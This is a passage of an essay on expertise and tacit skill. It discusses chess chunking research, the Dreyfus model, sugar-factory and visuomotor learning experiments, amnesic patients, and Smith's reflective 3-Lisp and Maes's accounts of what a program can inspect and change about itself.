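Chase and Simon proposed that strong players do better because they recognise chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces remembered as single units, and not simply because they have better memories. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but if each item is a label for a group of four or five pieces, a player can retain twenty or more. A master would lose this advantage on a random board because it contains few familiar groups. Chase and Simon identified the boundaries between chunks by looking for pauses of about two seconds as players placed the pieces. A later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, supported this method but found that masters used substantially larger chunks than the single master in the 1973 study.

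Chase and Simon agreed with the Dreyfuses about much of how experts think. They wrote that fast, unconscious perception replaces slow, conscious reasoning, and that experts probably can't observe this perception by introspection. But in Simon's theory, recognising a pattern also brings an action to mind. For example, a player who sees a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king may think of giving up a bishop to open an attack. This link between pattern and action is a production rule of the kind that expert systems use, with a pattern on the board as its condition.

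The Dreyfuses objected that a position contains several chunks, which will suggest several moves, and that Simon did not explain how the player chooses among them. They also thought a chunk was too isolated from the rest of the board. In their view, the player stores the position as "an unanalyzable whole".

Gobet and Chassy answer with two programs. CHREST learns by moving a simulated eye over positions from master games, taking in at most 25 squares at a time. It sorts the pieces in view through a branching series of tests, such as whether there is a white pawn on f2. When the pieces don't match the pattern stored at the end of a branch, the program adds a new branch. Chunks that keep recurring with small variations grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for the pieces that vary and can describe much larger parts of a position. The simulated eye rests on a spot for 272 milliseconds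 on average, compared with 260 for human masters.

CHREST's recall of random positions also improves slightly as it learns more chunks, because a few familiar groups of pieces appear by chance. Later experiments found the same small advantage in human masters, which Chase and Simon had missed in their study of three players. If masters stored positions only as unanalysable wholes, as the Dreyfuses' account implies, it is unclear why their experience would help them recall scattered pieces.

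The other program, CHUMP, links patterns to moves. When its chunks suggest different moves, it chooses by combining the number of chunks that favour each move with how often that move accompanied the pattern in the games it learned from. So a program can choose between moves without understanding the whole position. But CHUMP played poorly because it relied on recognition alone and never looked ahead, and its creators thought it had learned only a small part of what chess experts know. The evidence for the chunk theory is therefore stronger on what masters remember and where they look than on how they play so well.

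### Whether experts calculate

Strong players also look ahead through possible moves and replies. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, or even fewer, but are much better at finding the right moves to consider.

Gobet (2018), in *The Future of Expertise*, accused the Dreyfuses of ignoring this research. He wrote that in their theory experts neither search ahead nor think analytically, and he left it to future historians to explain how a theory so at odds with the data had become so influential. Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (2018). They pointed out that the sentence summarising the theory begins "When things are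 proceeding normally, experts don't solve problems". The Dreyfuses' 1986 book also has a section on "deliberative rationality", their name for the way experts reflect on their intuitions. It describes a chess master who senses an opportunity, works through sequences of moves and judges the resulting positions intuitively.

Stuart Dreyfus discussed de Groot in a 1982 paper, where he argued that looking ahead suits chess unusually well because the board contains everything relevant and a player can judge a future position as easily as the present one. Experts in other fields might rarely look ahead in a similar way.

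Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse*, answered that the 1986 book contradicts itself. It says that a master may calculate, but also that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving" and that conscious calculation reduces the expert to competence at best. He added that one of de Groot's three positions was quite ordinary, and that several players noticed it resembled positions or openings they knew. The players searched ahead in that position too.

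Gobet's original charge was too strong, since the book describes a master who calculates. His point about the ordinary position is harder to answer, because it concerns the normal conditions in which the Dreyfuses say experts don't solve problems. Asking players to think aloud may make them calculate more than they would at the board, but the grandmasters whose play suffered under time pressure presumably had some use for the extra time. In chess, then, part of expert performance comes from a procedure that players can report and programs can carry out. The choice of which moves to examine seems to depend on recognition, a point on which de Groot, Simon and the Dreyfuses largely agree.

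Calculation can also make up for a lack of recognition. In 1984 the Dreyfuses reported that the international master David Levy had beaten Cray Blitz, then the computer chess champion, by four games to none. They quoted Levy's view that a program beating the human champion was "a lot further away" than he had thought. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gobet and Chassy describe programs of this type as having no holistic understanding of positions. Deep Blue's victory counts against an assumption in step 5, because it shows that a system can lack the skill that human experts cannot state and still be much better than competent. It is no evidence about how Kasparov chose his moves.

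### Whether fifty thousand cases are rules

If an expert's skill consists of 50,000 kinds of situation, each with its own response, one could write it as 50,000 production rules. Feigenbaum would then seem to be right that expertise consists of rules.

The Dreyfuses would say that this leaves out the difficult part. New positions rarely match old ones exactly, so the player has to see what kind of position it is. *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986) quotes them as writing that a logic machine must list the features of two patterns and compare the lists, whereas people seem to recognise the similarity directly. McCarthy, who in 1958 had proposed giving programs common sense, replied that people can observe very little of what their own brains do, so failing to notice smaller steps in recognising a similarity doesn't prove that there are none. CHREST shows what such steps could look like,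 at least for chess.

A rule in this thin sense is very different from the rules of thumb that Feigenbaum hoped to collect. PUFF's 55 rules took a little under 50 hours with the physiologist. At that rate, 50,000 rules would take about 45,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time interviews. CHREST needs no interviews because it learns its patterns from recorded games.

But the thin sense may be enough for a reflective program. A metalevel could read a pattern such as "white pawn on f2, white king on g1". If a pattern kept suggesting a losing move, the program could find the pattern and remove its link to the move. It would have more trouble learning why the move loses, since the reason may not be in any of its 50,000 entries. Still, it would have a great deal of expert skill in a form it could inspect and change, even though no expert had ever stated any of it.

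### What experts notice and how their brains work

"Experts do not follow rules" can mean that experts don't notice themselves applying rules, which is a claim about experience, or that nothing in their brains works by applying rules, which is a claim about mechanism. The evidence for the claim about experience is good, at least for routine cases. Euthyphro and Feigenbaum's experts fit it, Kaplan seems to, and Chase and Simon accepted something very close to it.

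The Dreyfuses have much less evidence about the mechanism. Stuart Dreyfus cites a brain-imaging study of chess players in which amateurs and grandmasters showed bursts of activity in different regions. The researchers took this to mean that grandmasters were retrieving chunks from memory. Dreyfus objects that the images don't support that reading, and he concedes that the data don't show what is happening in either group's brains. He then returns to the description of experience, which he says shows that the expert sees what to do without using rules. Gobet and Chassy note that the brothers at various times considered holograms, neural networks and reinforcement learning as possible mechanisms. They dropped holograms and came to doubt the other two, although Stuart was later more hopeful about reinforcement learning.

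In *Mindless Machines* the Dreyfuses admitted that an expert driver's brain might be making millions of rapid inferences despite appearances. They answered that experts can match a present situation to one of tens of thousands of past ones, which "suggests" that the brain doesn't work like a program running rules of thumb. This is a reasonable guess, but CHREST, an ordinary symbolic program, also matches its input against a large store of patterns. Brey reports that Dreyfus himself regarded the evidence from psychology and neuroscience as inconclusive in both directions.

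How much this matters depends on where a program gets its rules. If they all come from interviews with experts, the five-step argument needs only the claim that experts can't report what produces their skill, whether or not their brains use rules. PUFF suggests that careful interviewers can considerably reduce how much experts leave unreported, at least in a narrow field.

If the program can write its own rules, neither claim about human experts is enough. Even if people use no rules, a program might match them by using rules, as a machine could balance a bicycle with the formula that cyclists don't know. The argument would have to show that no set of rules could reproduce the skill. Dreyfus called the opposing view the epistemological assumption, which holds that people can express everything they understand in rules that don't depend on context. According to Brey, this assumption was Dreyfus's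 most important target.

Brey illustrates the objection with the word "hot". A program reading a text needs a rule for deciding whether "hot" means spicy or high in temperature. It might choose "spicy" whenever the text has mentioned a peppery dish, but a peppery dish can also be hot from the oven. Another rule could deal with ovens, but it would have exceptions too. Dreyfus thought such additions would never end, because almost anything in a situation can turn out to be relevant. Language models now handle such ambiguities routinely, but they use learned weights rather than written rules, so their success doesn't refute him on this point.

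The objection is strongest when nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. A chess position has 64 squares and a fixed set of legal moves, and Brey notes that symbolic AI had its greatest successes on problems of this kind. Much of the Dreyfuses' evidence about experts comes from chess, where their case against rules is therefore weakest.

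## How people improve skills they cannot describe

Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare two drivers who have each frightened themselves by overtaking dangerously. The timid one tightens a rule and stays competent without becoming an expert. The other feels the fright fully, without asking what went wrong or why. Dreyfus and Dreyfus think this second driver will be a little less likely to hurry or overtake in similar situations, and has a much better chance of becoming a relaxed expert after enough frightening or, preferably, rewarding experiences.

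The second driver improves without revising any description of how to drive. The Dreyfuses cite no study of drivers to show that this works better than revising rules, and it has a drawback. Suppose the near miss happened at dusk, on a wet road, behind a slow lorry. A driver who asks why it happened may blame the wrong thing, but one who doesn't ask can only separate the effect of the dusk from the effect of the lorry through more experiences, some with one and not the other. This is a reasonable way to learn when mistakes are frequent and minor, but a bad one when a single mistake can kill.

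### Calculative and deliberative rationality

According to the Dreyfuses, experts who have time to deliberate challenge what their intuition recommends, and perhaps improve it, but do not replace it with a theory. The Dreyfuses call this deliberative rationality and contrast it with calculative rationality, the reasoning by which less skilled performers apply and improve their rules.

The Dreyfuses' main example is tunnel vision. Someone who interprets one event a certain way tends to interpret the next the same way, and after several events may hold a completely different view from the one an equally reasonable starting point would have produced. Suppose a doctor attributes a patient's tiredness to overwork. The doctor is then likely to attribute the patient's weight loss to skipped meals and the poor sleep to worry. The Dreyfuses advise experts to try seeing the situation in other ways,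 by reflecting or by listening sympathetically to people who see it differently.

This is reflection on a tacit skill, so the Dreyfuses clearly accept that people can do it. The doctor has to know which diagnosis came to mind and be able to look at the patient again with another one in mind, but does not have to know what prompted the first. In terms of the five-step argument, the doctor's self-representation includes what the skill produces but not how it works, which is enough for some deliberate correction.

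A second look may correct a diagnosis without improving the doctor's intuition. The Dreyfuses say only that deliberation may "perhaps" improve intuition, and they don't explain how. Under their theory, it would most likely do so indirectly. If the second diagnosis turns out to be right, that outcome strengthens the new response to similar patients, just as good and bad outcomes move learners beyond the competence stage.

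### The sugar factory

Psychologists have tested whether people who get better at a task also get better at explaining it. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which people controlled a simulated system on a computer and then answered written questions about it. Practice improved only their control of the system, and verbal instruction improved only their answers.

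The best-known of these systems is an imaginary sugar factory. On each turn the player chooses a workforce of between 100 and 1,200 people, and the aim is to keep output at 9,000 tons. The computer works out the new output from a formula that the player never sees:

new output = 2 × workforce − last output

Here the workforce is counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. Output can't go below 1,000 tons or above 12,000, and on about two-thirds of turns the computer moves it up or down by 1,000 at random. Before any random change, hiring 700 workers produces 8,000 tons if the last output was 6,000, but 6,000 tons if it was 8,000. Anyone who knew the formula could play well by choosing a workforce number halfway between the last output number and nine. Like Polanyi's formula for cycling, the rule is short, even if the people who play well can't state it.

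Berry and Broadbent also found that the better players tended to give worse answers to questions about the task. Nine of the ten correlations between control and answers were negative, although only one of the ten was individually statistically significant. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think that people learn in two ways. One is selective and takes effort, and people can report what they learn. The other is passive and builds up information about which events go together.

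Berry later co-wrote a paper that explains the negative correlations differently. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) argues that good players see less of the factory. Without the random shifts, a player who reached 9,000 tons and kept hiring 900 workers would get the same result every time, while a poor player would pass through many combinations of workforce and output. The questionnaire asks about combinations from all over the range. It might ask, for example, what happens if output is 6,000 tons and the player now hires 900 workers (output rises to 12,000 tons). A good player may never have been in that position.

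They tested this on 38 students, who each played two rounds of 30 turns. The students were on target about 8 times in the first round and 9 in the second, a gain too small to be statistically significant. In the second round, those who had seen more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37), as the explanation predicts. The results of a second experiment, with 81 students, fit the explanation less well. Students whose target changed from round to round saw more combinations than students with a fixed target (about 40 against 31) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (about 8 against 10).

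This objection weakens the claim that learning to control the factory interferes with learning to explain it. It doesn't explain why instruction alone failed to improve control, because people who had been given the information didn't need to discover it while playing. But Berry and Broadbent also found that instruction did improve control when people talked aloud as they played, although talking aloud had no effect without instruction. So people could use what they had been told, provided something made them apply it when making each choice.

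Later work also cast doubt on the idea that players can't say what they have learned. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (Marescaux, 1997) examined the knowledge people gained from running the sugar factory. It concluded that this knowledge was accessible to consciousness and found little evidence of a strong split between skill and verbal knowledge. A questionnaire may ask about the wrong things. The sugar factory is decent evidence that practice improves people's performance faster than it improves their answers, but it does little to show that their skill can't be described.

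### Learning that works against an instruction

More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which people learned, without intending to or noticing, something they would have been better off not learning. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), 18 people used wrist movements to send a cursor to one of eight targets spaced 45 degrees apart in a ring. After they had practiced normally, the computer rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees counterclockwise, so that a movement straight at a target missed it by 45 degrees.

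People who get no explanation usually adapt to such a rotation gradually. Mazzoni and Krakauer let one group miss twice, then explained the rotation and told them to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise. The group's errors immediately fell to nearly zero, but then grew steadily as the cursor drifted away from the target they were trying to hit and towards the neighbouring one they were aiming at.

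To explain this, the researchers propose that the brain predicts where the cursor will go and adjusts later movements when the prediction is wrong. On this account, when someone aims at the neighbouring target, their brain predicts that the cursor will land there. The cursor lands 45 degrees away, on the proper target, so the brain adjusts later movements even though the person has succeeded.

Taylor and Ivry (2011) turned this explanation into a mathematical model in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*. In a simplified version, *a* is how many degrees clockwise of the proper target the person aims, and *x* is how many degrees of clockwise shift adaptation has added to the hand's movement.

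- The cursor misses the proper target by *a* + *x* − 45.
- The cursor misses the point of aim by *x* − 45.
- After each movement, *x* grows by *B*(45 − *x*), where *B* is a small learning rate.

With the instructed aim of 45 degrees and no adaptation yet, the first quantity is zero and the person hits the target. But the growth of *x* depends on the second quantity, which doesn't contain *a* at all. With *B* at 0.02, a value Taylor and Ivry used in a simulation, the first movement adds 0.9 degrees, and *x* passes 22 degrees after about 35 movements. If the person never changed their aim, the cursor would end up on the neighbouring target. (Researchers dispute whether the process is really this indifferent to the goal. According to the theory in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, misses of the target drive both conscious re-aiming and hidden adaptation, which compete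 with each other.)

Two other results suggest that the drift came from learning rather than carelessness or fatigue. When Mazzoni and Krakauer switched the rotation off and told people to aim normally, the instructed group still missed by about 14 degrees on average, similar to the group given no strategy. And when people practised aiming at the neighbouring target without any rotation, they could return to normal aiming within one movement, so the strategy alone caused no lasting error. In interviews, everyone in the instructed group said they were frustrated at getting worse, and nobody could describe the errors driving the change.

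Telling people the right strategy doesn't seem to reduce the implicit learning they need to do. In Wang, Bao and Tays (2019), *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning*, people practised reaching towards imaginary targets before they encountered a 30-degree rotation. This practice did not help them adapt. When the researchers pointed out that the same strategy would work in both conditions, people started better but still had to adapt gradually.

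These experiments count against the assumption that the five-step argument needs to get from step 3 to step 4, at least for people. The instructed group had a complete and correct description of the problem, but their movements changed through a process that did not use it. That process ordinarily keeps people accurate when they are tired or pick up an unfamiliar tool, but in this experiment it made them worse at the task while reducing the kind of error it corrects.

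### What people with amnesia can learn

Evidence also comes from patients whose brain damage prevents them from forming new memories that they can report. The most famous of them, H.M., had the inner part of the temporal lobe surgically removed on both sides of his brain. He practised drawing while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and got much better over several sessions, although he had no conscious memory of having done the task before.

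Other patients have shown the same pattern. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia on rotor pursuit, a task of keeping a stylus on a spot that moves in a circle, and all 28 learned it normally. They also studied a patient called Boswell, who acquired and retained motor skills as well as matched controls despite having one of the most severe impairments on record for learning facts of any kind. McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning*, tested a woman known as L.S.J. on four motor tasks and found that she could improve too. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) reports that L.S.J. had been a skilled amateur viola player before encephalitis destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus, a structure needed for new memories of facts and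 events.

The effect extends beyond movement. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, asked people to predict one of two outcomes from cues only loosely connected with them. Patients with amnesia improved from 50 per cent correct, the level expected from guessing, to about 65 per cent, at the same rate as healthy people.

If somebody erased the driving program's record of skids every night, Metarule B, which lowers the speed in a rule after two recorded skids, would rarely apply, and the program would improve very little. H.M. lost the equivalent record but still got better from one session to the next.

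However, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) point out in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that H.M. received verbal instructions each time he did the task. He could understand and use them for as long as he remembered them, but he could not carry that knowledge to the next session by himself. His case is therefore strong evidence that people can keep an improvement without keeping a memory they can report, but weaker evidence that they can improve in the first place without thinking about the task.

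### Where hidden adaptation stops

If implicit adaptation were only slow, it should take over from conscious strategy with enough practice. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) had 12 people practice with a 45-degree rotation for an hour a day over five days, a total of 3,808 movements. Before each movement, people tapped a touch screen to show where they meant to aim. The researchers subtracted this aim from the hand's actual direction and counted the difference as implicit adaptation.

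By the end of the first day, people were compensating almost perfectly, with about 28 degrees of deliberate aiming and 17 degrees of hidden adaptation. Four more days of practice did not increase the hidden adaptation on average. On the fifth day it was 14 degrees, and deliberate aiming was 31.

The averages hide very large differences between people. By the end, five of the 12 seemed to be relying mostly on strategy and two on adaptation alone. But those two had been tapping on or near the target every time, and one of them later said that the rotation seemed to have been removed. When asked to aim straight at the target with no strategy, everyone missed, but nobody by the full 45 degrees that complete adaptation should have produced. The tapping measure therefore seems trustworthy for the group but doubtful for individuals.

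Wilterson and Taylor also tried a mirror reversal, in which hidden adaptation is a hindrance. To hit a target left of the midline, a person has to aim to the right, and the cursor then appears on the left. Hidden adaptation pushes the hand further right to bring the cursor back towards the aim, but this sends the cursor further left. In a second group of 12 people, hidden adaptation was about 8 degrees in this unhelpful direction on the first day and shrank to about 2 by the fifth. People solved the task almost entirely by aiming deliberately.

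This changes how H.M.'s case looks, because he too worked with a mirror. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, review studies in which people reported where they were aiming, and conclude that strategy accounts for more than 90 per cent of learning in mirror reversal. They suggest that H.M. may have worked out strategies within each session, though he could not remember them afterwards. Their suggestion doesn't explain his improvement between sessions, and it applies less easily to Boswell or to the 28 patients who learned rotor pursuit.

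According to the same review, the two kinds of learning differ in several other ways. Strategies scale with the size of the rotation, while hidden adaptation is about the same for a wide range of sizes. A strategy learned with one target works for others and mostly carries over to the other hand, but hidden adaptation is limited to directions close to the one practised. Strategies also still work when feedback is delayed, whereas the delay severely disrupts hidden adaptation. However, people switch erratically between strategies and sometimes correct for a disturbance that isn't there. Hidden adaptation can partly correct the resulting errors.

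Adapting a movement one can already make is also different from learning a new one. Tsay and colleagues argue in their review that new skills usually begin with reasoning about which actions have which effects, and that it would be hard to find a motor skill that needs no explicit strategy. However, Deng, Liufu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics*, cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which people tracking a moving target with completely unfamiliar controls quickly built a new way of moving, apparently without relying on any explicit process. Tsay and colleagues also warn that most of the evidence comes from simple tasks that people largely master within minutes, so the limit of about 15 degrees on cursor movements may not have a counterpart in surgery or chess.

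Some skill that looks tacit may also have started as strategy. According to the review, people who have reasoned out a response and practised it enough can retrieve it from memory without working it out again. This is close to Feigenbaum's idea of compiled rules. The reviewers think that people can usually still report and override such a response if they have enough time, but that some may lose the ability to put it into words.

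### Whether experts should think about technique

The Dreyfuses warn that experts who think about their rules fall back to mere competence, and some evidence from sport supports this. Stanley and Krakauer cite work by Beilock and colleagues which found that experts perform worse when they monitor what they are doing step by step. Typing is another example. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (Shepherd, 2017) describes a study by Logan and Crump of typists who averaged 68 words a minute. When asked to type only the letters in a word that belonged to one hand, they became much slower and less accurate. They could type whole words fluently without knowing which hand typed which letter.

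Unlike the Dreyfuses, the philosopher Barbara Montero and the sports psychologists John Toner and Aidan Moran argue that experts keep improving by paying conscious attention to their technique. This is compatible with Beilock's result, because attention can harm performance now and still improve it later. A golfer who has practised a slightly faulty swing thousands of times will repeat the fault automatically. To correct it, the golfer may have to notice the position of an elbow, play worse for a while, and practise the new swing until it no longer needs attention. The Dreyfuses' learner, who learns only from good and bad outcomes, could keep the faulty swing because it is good enough to win most of the time.

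Stanley and Krakauer argue that skill consists of motor acuity, which is the precision and smoothness that come with practice, and knowledge of what to do. A tennis player needs a steady arm and also needs to know which shot to play. They use Ryle's example of a clown as evidence that skill is under rational control. The clown trips and tumbles on purpose, at the right moment and without getting hurt, which someone who merely had a habit of falling over could not do.

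But their argument doesn't refute step 1, because they deny that people must be able to put such knowledge into words. As with Stanley and Williamson's account of know-how, the knowledge could be propositional and still be useless to a knowledge engineer.

### Correcting a process one cannot observe

People can therefore improve without describing what they are improving, but the process that does this in the cursor experiments can't set its own goal. To see what happens when people have time to notice that something is wrong, Taylor and Ivry repeated Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment with 320 movements under the rotation, about four times as many as in the original. Ten people could see the neighbouring targets throughout. Their drift reached about 15 degrees after some 64 movements and then reversed, and by the end they missed by 0.3 degrees on average.

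They seem to have done it by changing their aim. If hidden adaptation has added 20 degrees, a person who aims 25 degrees clockwise instead of 45 will hit the target again. Two of the ten changed abruptly and the other eight more gradually. A few people said afterwards that they had started aiming somewhere between the two targets, or straight at the proper one. They didn't need to know that hidden adaptation existed, because they could see where the cursor landed and choose where to aim.

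A smaller error may not be enough to prompt a correction. For another ten people, the neighbouring targets disappeared as soon as the hand began to move. They drifted less, by about 10 degrees at most, but never fully corrected the drift and were still missing by about 6 degrees at the end.

Even the people who got back on target had worked around the hidden process without changing what it had learned. When Taylor and Ivry switched off the rotation and asked them to aim straight at the target, they missed by an average of 19 degrees, more than they had ever drifted while the rotation was on.

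## What a reflective program can change about itself

The people in the cursor experiments couldn't access the process that made their movements drift, so they changed their aim instead. A program seems better placed, because the code that produces its behaviour is also data that another part of the program can read and edit. But according to step 2 of the argument, a reflective system can deliberately change only what its self-representation describes. The idea goes back to Brian Cantwell Smith, who developed a theory of reflection in his doctoral work at MIT and built a version of the programming language Lisp to demonstrate it.

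### Smith's requirements and the capsized canoe

Smith, in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, lists three things a system needs to reason about itself. The first is an account of itself, stored inside it, because a name alone would give it nothing to reason with. The second is a two-way causal connection between the account and the system. Without this connection, Smith writes, the account would be as useless as the words of a drunk who talks about the evils of drink without realising that they apply to him. The third is a suitable vantage point, far enough away for the system to have itself in focus but close enough to see the important details.

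Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing when they capsized, not a general description of themselves. They might conclude that they should lean downstream when leaving an eddy. This conclusion must then affect how they paddle, because reflection is useless if they only enjoy picturing an improved self and then capsize in the same way.

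When people revise a description of their own behaviour, the behaviour doesn't always change. A canoeist may believe the advice to lean downstream and still lean the wrong way. A reflective programming language guarantees that the behaviour follows the description, which gives a program an advantage. But the advice helps only a canoeist who can already lean without tipping the boat over, and it doesn't describe how to do that. Reflection has changed when the canoeist leans, while the balance needed to do it may be as tacit as a cyclist's.

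Debuggers, the tools programmers use to find faults, already come close to meeting the requirements. A debugger can pause a program, show its current values and let the programmer change them before it continues. It reads the machine's own working records, which are always accurate because the machine runs on them. The vantage point is more of a problem, because the debugger keeps its own records in the same place and, as Smith describes it, has to tiptoe around them.

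### 3-Lisp's tower of interpreters

Programmers had long written interpreters for Lisp in Lisp, largely because doing so helps to explain the language. Such an interpreter is an account of Lisp stored in Lisp, so it meets the first requirement, but it fails the second because it can't look up a value that the interpreter actually running the computer has stored for a variable.

Smith's language 3-Lisp connects the two. Picture a program run by an interpreter that is itself written in 3-Lisp. A second copy of the interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. Smith calls this a reflective tower. A program can reach into it by calling a reflective procedure, which runs one level up, as if it were part of the interpreter that is running the program. There it receives two things that a program normally can't see:

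- The environment is the list of variables and their current values.
- The continuation is whatever remains to be computed once the present step has a result.

Suppose a program has set x to 36 and is about to divide x by y. When the interpreter reaches y, the environment has a value for x but may not have one for y. The continuation is to divide 36 by the result and then run the rest of the program. Ordinarily, a missing value for y would cause an error. Maes gives a short reflective procedure that uses y's value if the environment contains one and otherwise sets y to 1. If y is 12, the program gets 3, and if y is missing, it gets 36.

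A procedure can also alter the continuation. One of Smith's examples, QUIT, discards it, so if the program called QUIT in place of y, the division would never happen. 3-Lisp provides the vantage point by giving a reflective procedure its own environment and continuation, one level up, so that it can change the ones below without disrupting its own execution.

A computer can implement an infinite tower without storing every level separately, because all but a few levels only run the standard interpreter. The interpreter's account of itself is only 34 lines long. One of those lines makes the interpreter call a reflective procedure directly, as part of its own work, instead of interpreting the procedure's code step by step as it normally would.

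In these examples, a programmer decided what to change, such as using 1 for a missing value, and 3-Lisp only made the change easy to carry out. Smith warned against expecting powerful skills to arise automatically from a program's ability to reason about its own reasoning. 3-Lisp is good evidence about what a program can access, but not that it will find improvements.

### One interpreter described in three ways

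3-Lisp programs can inspect and change environments and continuations because these belong to the theory of Lisp that Smith built into the language. He points out that other theories would also fit. The lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions, has no environments, and a reflective Lisp based on it would probably give programs different things to inspect and change. Smith thought that people, too, can reflect on themselves only through some theory of themselves, and that the facts never determine which theory to use. This is what he meant by "theory relativity".

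Maes makes the point concrete by giving three descriptions of a Lisp interpreter.

| Description | What it names | What a program can do with it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation as a single step | The expression, the environment, the continuation and the interpreter as a whole | Add something before or after an evaluation | How evaluation works inside |
| Evaluation by kind of expression | Numbers, variables, quoted expressions, built-in functions and defined functions | Change how the interpreter handles one kind | The continuation |
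| Machine operations | Registers (the machine's small working stores), saving, restoring and jumping | Analyse and manage the use of time and memory | The way evaluating an expression involves evaluating its parts |

One change the second description allows is to scoping, the rule for where a function looks up its variables. Suppose a function that adds tax to a price receives the price when another part of the program calls it, but has to find the tax elsewhere. The caller has set the tax to 2 and calls the function with a price of 10.

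In the original version of Maes's second interpreter, which she labels lexical, the function can access only the values passed to it. It has the price but not the tax, so it fails. Under dynamic scoping, the function can also access the caller's variables, including the tax, so it returns 12. A program switches from the first rule to the second by replacing the helper routine that builds the function's environment. The old routine fills that environment with only the values passed to the function. The new one, which differs only in its name and one other word, also adds the caller's environment.

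The first description doesn't allow this change, because it represents all of evaluation by the one word "eval" and doesn't represent the scoping rule separately. It does name the continuation, so a program could use it to discard the rest of a computation, as QUIT does. The second description has no term for the continuation. When its interpreter evaluates part of an expression, it waits for the answer, and nothing represents what it will do next. Smith says that if he had based 3-Lisp on a description of this kind, reflective procedures couldn't have affected the order in which things happen.

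So a more detailed description isn't always more powerful. The third is the most detailed, but a programmer who wanted to change the scoping rule would have to work out which saves, restores and jumps together implement it.

The edit to the scoping rule is tiny, but it affects every call to a programmer-defined function. A function that used to stop with an error may now use the value of an unrelated variable with the same name. The interpreter keeps no list of the functions that relied on the old rule. Maes warns that reflection can make a system harder for its programmers to understand, since the running program may no longer be the one they wrote.

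A system's vocabulary can change. Smith wrote two interpreters for 3-Lisp's predecessor, one that hides the continuation and one that names it. A program that could rewrite its own interpreter might replace the first with the second, and its later computations would then have a continuation to work with. But it would need a reason to look for something it had no word for, and in this case Smith supplied the reason. Theory relativity limits what a program can do with its current description but leaves open whether the program could acquire a better one.

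### What stays out of reach

The two limits in Maes's footnote, an incomplete self-representation and a kernel that the system can't modify, have different causes. The self-representation is incomplete because a designer could add the continuation to the second description, then the registers, then the temperature of the chip, and there would always be something else to add. The system can't modify the kernel because it needs the kernel to run.

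Addition is an example of something that stays implicit in 3-Lisp. When the interpreter evaluates 2 + 3, its code contains only an instruction to add the numbers. The interpreter one level up runs that code, so it has to add them too, and its own code contains the same instruction. This repeats at every level of the tower, and on a real computer the circuits finally do the sum. A program could replace addition with a different procedure, but it couldn't use 3-Lisp's description of itself to find out how the built-in one works.

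Smith says that a description absorbs a feature when it explains the feature by using it. Logicians do this when they explain that "P and Q" is true if P is true and Q is true. The explanation is correct, but it wouldn't help anyone who didn't already understand "and". 3-Lisp also absorbs whatever actually makes the program run, which is a much larger thing. It has no way to refer to a running process because, Smith writes, "we have no theory of what a process is." His thesis promises access to all aspects of a program's state, but this has to mean all the aspects his theory recognises.

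The problem remains at the next level up. Smith compares moving up a level to interrupting a conversation to settle what a word means. The speakers have to use other words to do this, and they leave those words unexamined for the moment. In the same way, a reflective procedure can inspect the environment of the program below while relying on an environment of its own.

These limits support the five-step argument less than they may seem to. Like Ryle's regress, they show that something must remain in the background, but not that it includes any of the skills that distinguish an expert. Smith wanted the kernel to be small and simple, with reflection available for unusual cases. A program's feel for a tightening curve could lie entirely outside the kernel, in code the program can edit.

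### Code that runs and statements that inform

In most of the languages Maes surveys, the code that runs the system is also its description of itself, which she calls procedural reflection. This makes the causal connection easy, because with only one representation the system can't behave differently from its description.

The drawback is that the same code has to be both efficient enough to run the system and a good basis for reasoning about it. Suppose the driving program must choose a braking rule within a tenth of a second. The interpreter's code determines how long the choice takes, but that time isn't written anywhere in the code. To find it, a metarule would have to time the interpreter or analyse its code, and shortcuts that made the code faster could easily make it harder to analyse.

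In declarative reflection, the self-representation consists of statements about the system, for example that its reasoning must stay within some limit of time or memory. Smith wanted something similar for a program that repairs electronic circuits. An engineer might tell it to check capacitors first because they fail more often than resistors, and the program's reasoning would change simply because the statement was there. A metarule can use such statements directly, but the interpreter has to find a way to make them true. Maes says the interpreter would have to be more intelligent, and in 1988 she considered it an open question how far anyone could build such systems. She adds that the two kinds of reflection are ends of a continuum, and places a logic-based language called FOL somewhere in the middle.

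Declarative reflection does not by itself get around step 4. If the driving program has no term for the shape of a curve, its builder could add the statement "the car slows down before a curve tightens" to its self-representation. The program would then have a description of the skill it lacks, but it could slow down at the right moment only if its interpreter found a way to comply with the statement, which would mean acquiring the skill.

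3-Lisp has the opposite weakness. Its programs can set x to 3 and test whether x is 3, but Smith points out that they can't assert that x is 3. A program could replace its scoping rule but not assert that the old rule had caused errors. Smith therefore didn't consider 3-Lisp fully reflective.

### Access to a part and knowledge of what it does

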